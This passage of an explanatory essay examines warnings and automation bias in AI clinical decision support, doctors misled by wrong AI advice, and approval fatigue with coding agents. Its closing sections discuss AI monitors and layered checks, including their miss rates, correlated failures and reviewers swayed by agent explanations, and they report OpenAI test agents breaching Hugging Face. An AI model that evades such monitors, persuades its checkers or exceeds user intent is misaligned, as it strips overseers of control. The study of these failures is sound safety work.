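| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The error rates are rough, because when two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 after correction for chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious weakness is that the doctors saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote better notes would appear to give better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

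### Getting clinicians to act

At first the red warnings hardly changed what clinicians did. In both the group that saw the warnings and the group without the tool, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Counting how many warnings went away would have hidden this, because some went away even when clinicians never saw them. In the group without the tool, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red warning and about 40% ended with one, presumably because some problems disappear when a clinician finishes writing the notes.

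The share of visits with an unresolved red warning later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. By then, engineers had cut the average delay to under three seconds, after Penda found that warnings arrived too late when many people used the system. Penda had also adjusted the thresholds so that the tool stopped recommending tests the clinics could not do. From March, managers discussed real cases with staff, chose a clinician in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

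Each of these changes fits a different explanation of why clinicians dismiss warnings. Faster warnings help people who are too busy to go back, better thresholds help those who have learned to discount the tool, and coaching may help those who noticed a warning but preferred their own plan. Because Penda made the changes close together, the study cannot show which mattered most. Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also gives them a reason to clear warnings, which they can sometimes do just by rewording a note. The average also hides differences between clinicians, since the best tenth eventually left almost no red warnings unresolved, while those with the highest rates of unresolved warnings got worse towards the end.

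Penda had already run into two familiar problems during testing. It first showed warnings when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Showing the warnings earlier made the plan easier to change. The first design also showed nothing when the tool had nothing to flag, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick solved this by showing them that there was no warning.

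The unknown error rate is harder to fix. Visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis contained a diagnostic error 46% of the time, compared with 21% for those that ended green. For tests, the error rates were 29% after red and 31% after green. A clinician would therefore have been sensible to heed red warnings about diagnosis and discount those about tests, but nothing on the screen showed that red was informative for diagnosis and not for tests.

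### The same tool without the coaching

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same tool with 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025. This time nobody offered the clinicians incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect.

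The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably used the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and they may have kept what they learned. The notes were again better in the group with the tool.

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in only 284 cases.

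Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions they had followed it at least in part. These clinicians resemble the airline pilots who responded to a TCAS instruction by manoeuvring in the right direction but too weakly. A count of ignored warnings would have missed most of the unjustified decisions.

If the panel was right, false alarms do not explain the weak response well, because so little of the advice was bad. Some alerts may still not have been worth acting on in full. A clinician with a full waiting room and a typical consultation of 11 minutes might accept that a suggestion is reasonable but do only the most important part of it.

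### Doctors given wrong advice

AI can also do harm when people believe it too readily. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In an earlier preprint of the trial, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not prevent the problem.

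The trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with working alone. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore come from good advice improving results, rather than from the errors making them worse.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The source of the advice may therefore not have mattered. This supports the view that AI changes little, since people have always had to decide when to trust a confident colleague.

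Automation bias can also occur when a suggestion is only a category, with no argument or fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. The review calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

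The radiologists had some excuse for trusting the system. The researchers had arranged for its first ten suggestions to be correct to build up that trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had fair evidence that it was more accurate than it was. People who try an AI system on easy questions before relying on it for hard ones could be misled in a similar way.

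### When the advice comes with a source

A language model can also cite evidence, which an ordinary alarm cannot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 34% of the time if no cited source supported it and 77% of the time if one did. But when the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 92% of the time if no cited source supported the model and 35% of the time if one did.

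The source therefore made doctors more willing to change their minds in either direction. Whether that helps depends on how often the model is the one that is right. If one of the two is right, and the probability that it is the model is *p*, doctors end up with more correct answers when a source is present if

0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) > 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 0.57. A doctor who disagrees with a model that is usually right should find this an acceptable trade, but a specialist who is usually right should be more careful. Neither is likely to know *p*.

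The comparison also needs caution because the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to think the source agreed. The study is still the best evidence here that the reasons an AI gives can both improve and worsen how people respond to its advice.

### Saying less to save time

An AI can also adapt a warning to the person receiving it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people who watched numbers for four simulated drones and clicked on any that became dangerous. Before each roughly 17-second scene, participants read a briefing on some of the problems to come. A voice assistant warned them during the scene.

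For one group, the assistant announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it had used up its speaking time and could only beep. For the other group, software estimated what the listener already knew from the briefing. If the listener expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant said only "battery low" and used the time it saved for something else.

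People with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. They understood the shortened warnings almost as reliably as the full ones, reaching a correct target 95% of the time compared with 98%. They also reached it about half a second sooner with the shortened warnings. Almost all the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. In those scenes, the adaptive group caught 86% and the other group 75%.

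Short phrasing was probably not the main reason, because the adaptive assistant also chose different problems to announce and saved time for late ones. It warned about 83% of the problems that began near the end of a scene, while the other assistant warned about none. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of what the assistant said from the effect of when it said it. The result fits the overload explanation well, since people did better when the assistant left out things they already knew.

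The assistant had two advantages that one in real use might lack. All its warnings were true, so participants had no reason to discount them, and it had exact information about what each person had read. At Marshall, an assistant that assumed a normal handover would have left out the leak alarms, which the incoming operator needed to hear about.

### What an AI leaves out

Users may assume a hazard is absent because an AI didn't mention it, even if the AI wasn't checking for it. Shin gave four language models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, and also something immediately dangerous, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the danger nearly every time when told to report every significant finding. When told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in only 8% of cases and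 Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

People given a narrow task also fail to report things outside it. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. The radiologists at least knew what their task was, but a clinician using a hospital's AI system may not know what instructions it received, and so cannot tell whether the lack of a warning about a collapsed lung is evidence that there isn't one.

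One leading model kept reporting the dangers, so the problem is not universal. When a separate AI system was asked openly what was missing, it restored every omitted finding in 24 test cases. That is encouraging, but other language models did the scoring, with spot checks by the author. If the models share blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

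A coding agent can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and by default many agents ask permission before doing anything risky. Each request is a small warning, and the user can approve or refuse the action. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

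A 93% approval rate is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 60 that are harmless but unhelpful. A careless user refuses 70 at random and lets through about nine of the 10 harmful ones. Both approve 93% of requests. The rate alone would prove that users approve harmful requests only if more than 7% of requests were harmful.

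Users refuse only about one in every 14 requests they answer, so the interruptions seldom change anything. This favours the kind of habituation that let train drivers cancel a horn by reflex. To find out whether users still read the requests, a company could plant some harmful ones in a safe test environment and count how many people refuse them.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become better at spotting when to step in, or the people who kept using the agent may have differed from the start. In either case, they were monitoring a machine that usually works, which people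 are bad at doing for long periods.

Staff at AI companies face the same decision about when to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert on 27 June 2026 drew attention to suspicious activity by agents OpenAI was testing, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

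### Layers of AI checking AI

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic let a second AI system decide which of an agent's actions to block. In Anthropic's own tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Nobody has published a comparable miss rate for tired users, so it is hard to say whether the change improves safety or only saves users clicks.

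A developer would not normally rely on only one such check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends defence in depth and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it.

As with any layered defence, the protection is much weaker if the same condition defeats several layers. Language models can be expected to fail together, because companies train them on similar text with similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the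 time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

This figure describes which wrong answer two models give once both have failed, but the strength of a second layer depends on how often it fails when the first one does. Answering exam questions is also very different from spotting a harmful command. But Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, adjusted for each model's accuracy and again found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. If mistakes in safety checks also become more alike as models improve, replacing two weak checks with two strong ones will help less than their separate test results suggest.

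Using a model from another company may help a little, and Shin's results suggest that asking the second model a different question can help a lot. A safeguard that does not use a language model should be more independent. For example, a rule that cuts the agent's computer off from the internet is closer to the Therac-20's interlocks, because it works even if no model recognises a bad command.

### Reviewing an agent's work

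Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based the example on documents published by real developers. One hazard they identified is that an order to stop the agent comes too late, because monitoring happens after the agent has finished or because staff need time to agree. Another is gradual drift, in which exceptions to the permission rules pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. The same pressures, such as saving time and reducing alert fatigue, cause these changes, so several safeguards weaken together. This is close to Rasmussen's account of work moving towards the accident boundary.

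Carlucci and colleagues' point about human review is the most relevant to warnings. A reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. They argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so a lighter workload would not prevent it. They had no data from inside a company and present this as a possibility. They also used a language model to suggest some of the hazards, and acknowledge that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

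Anthropic's automatic check guards against a similar risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the second AI system, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something harmful. Human reviewers usually see those explanations. A company could test whether seeing them makes reviewers miss faults by giving reviewers code with known faults, showing the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.
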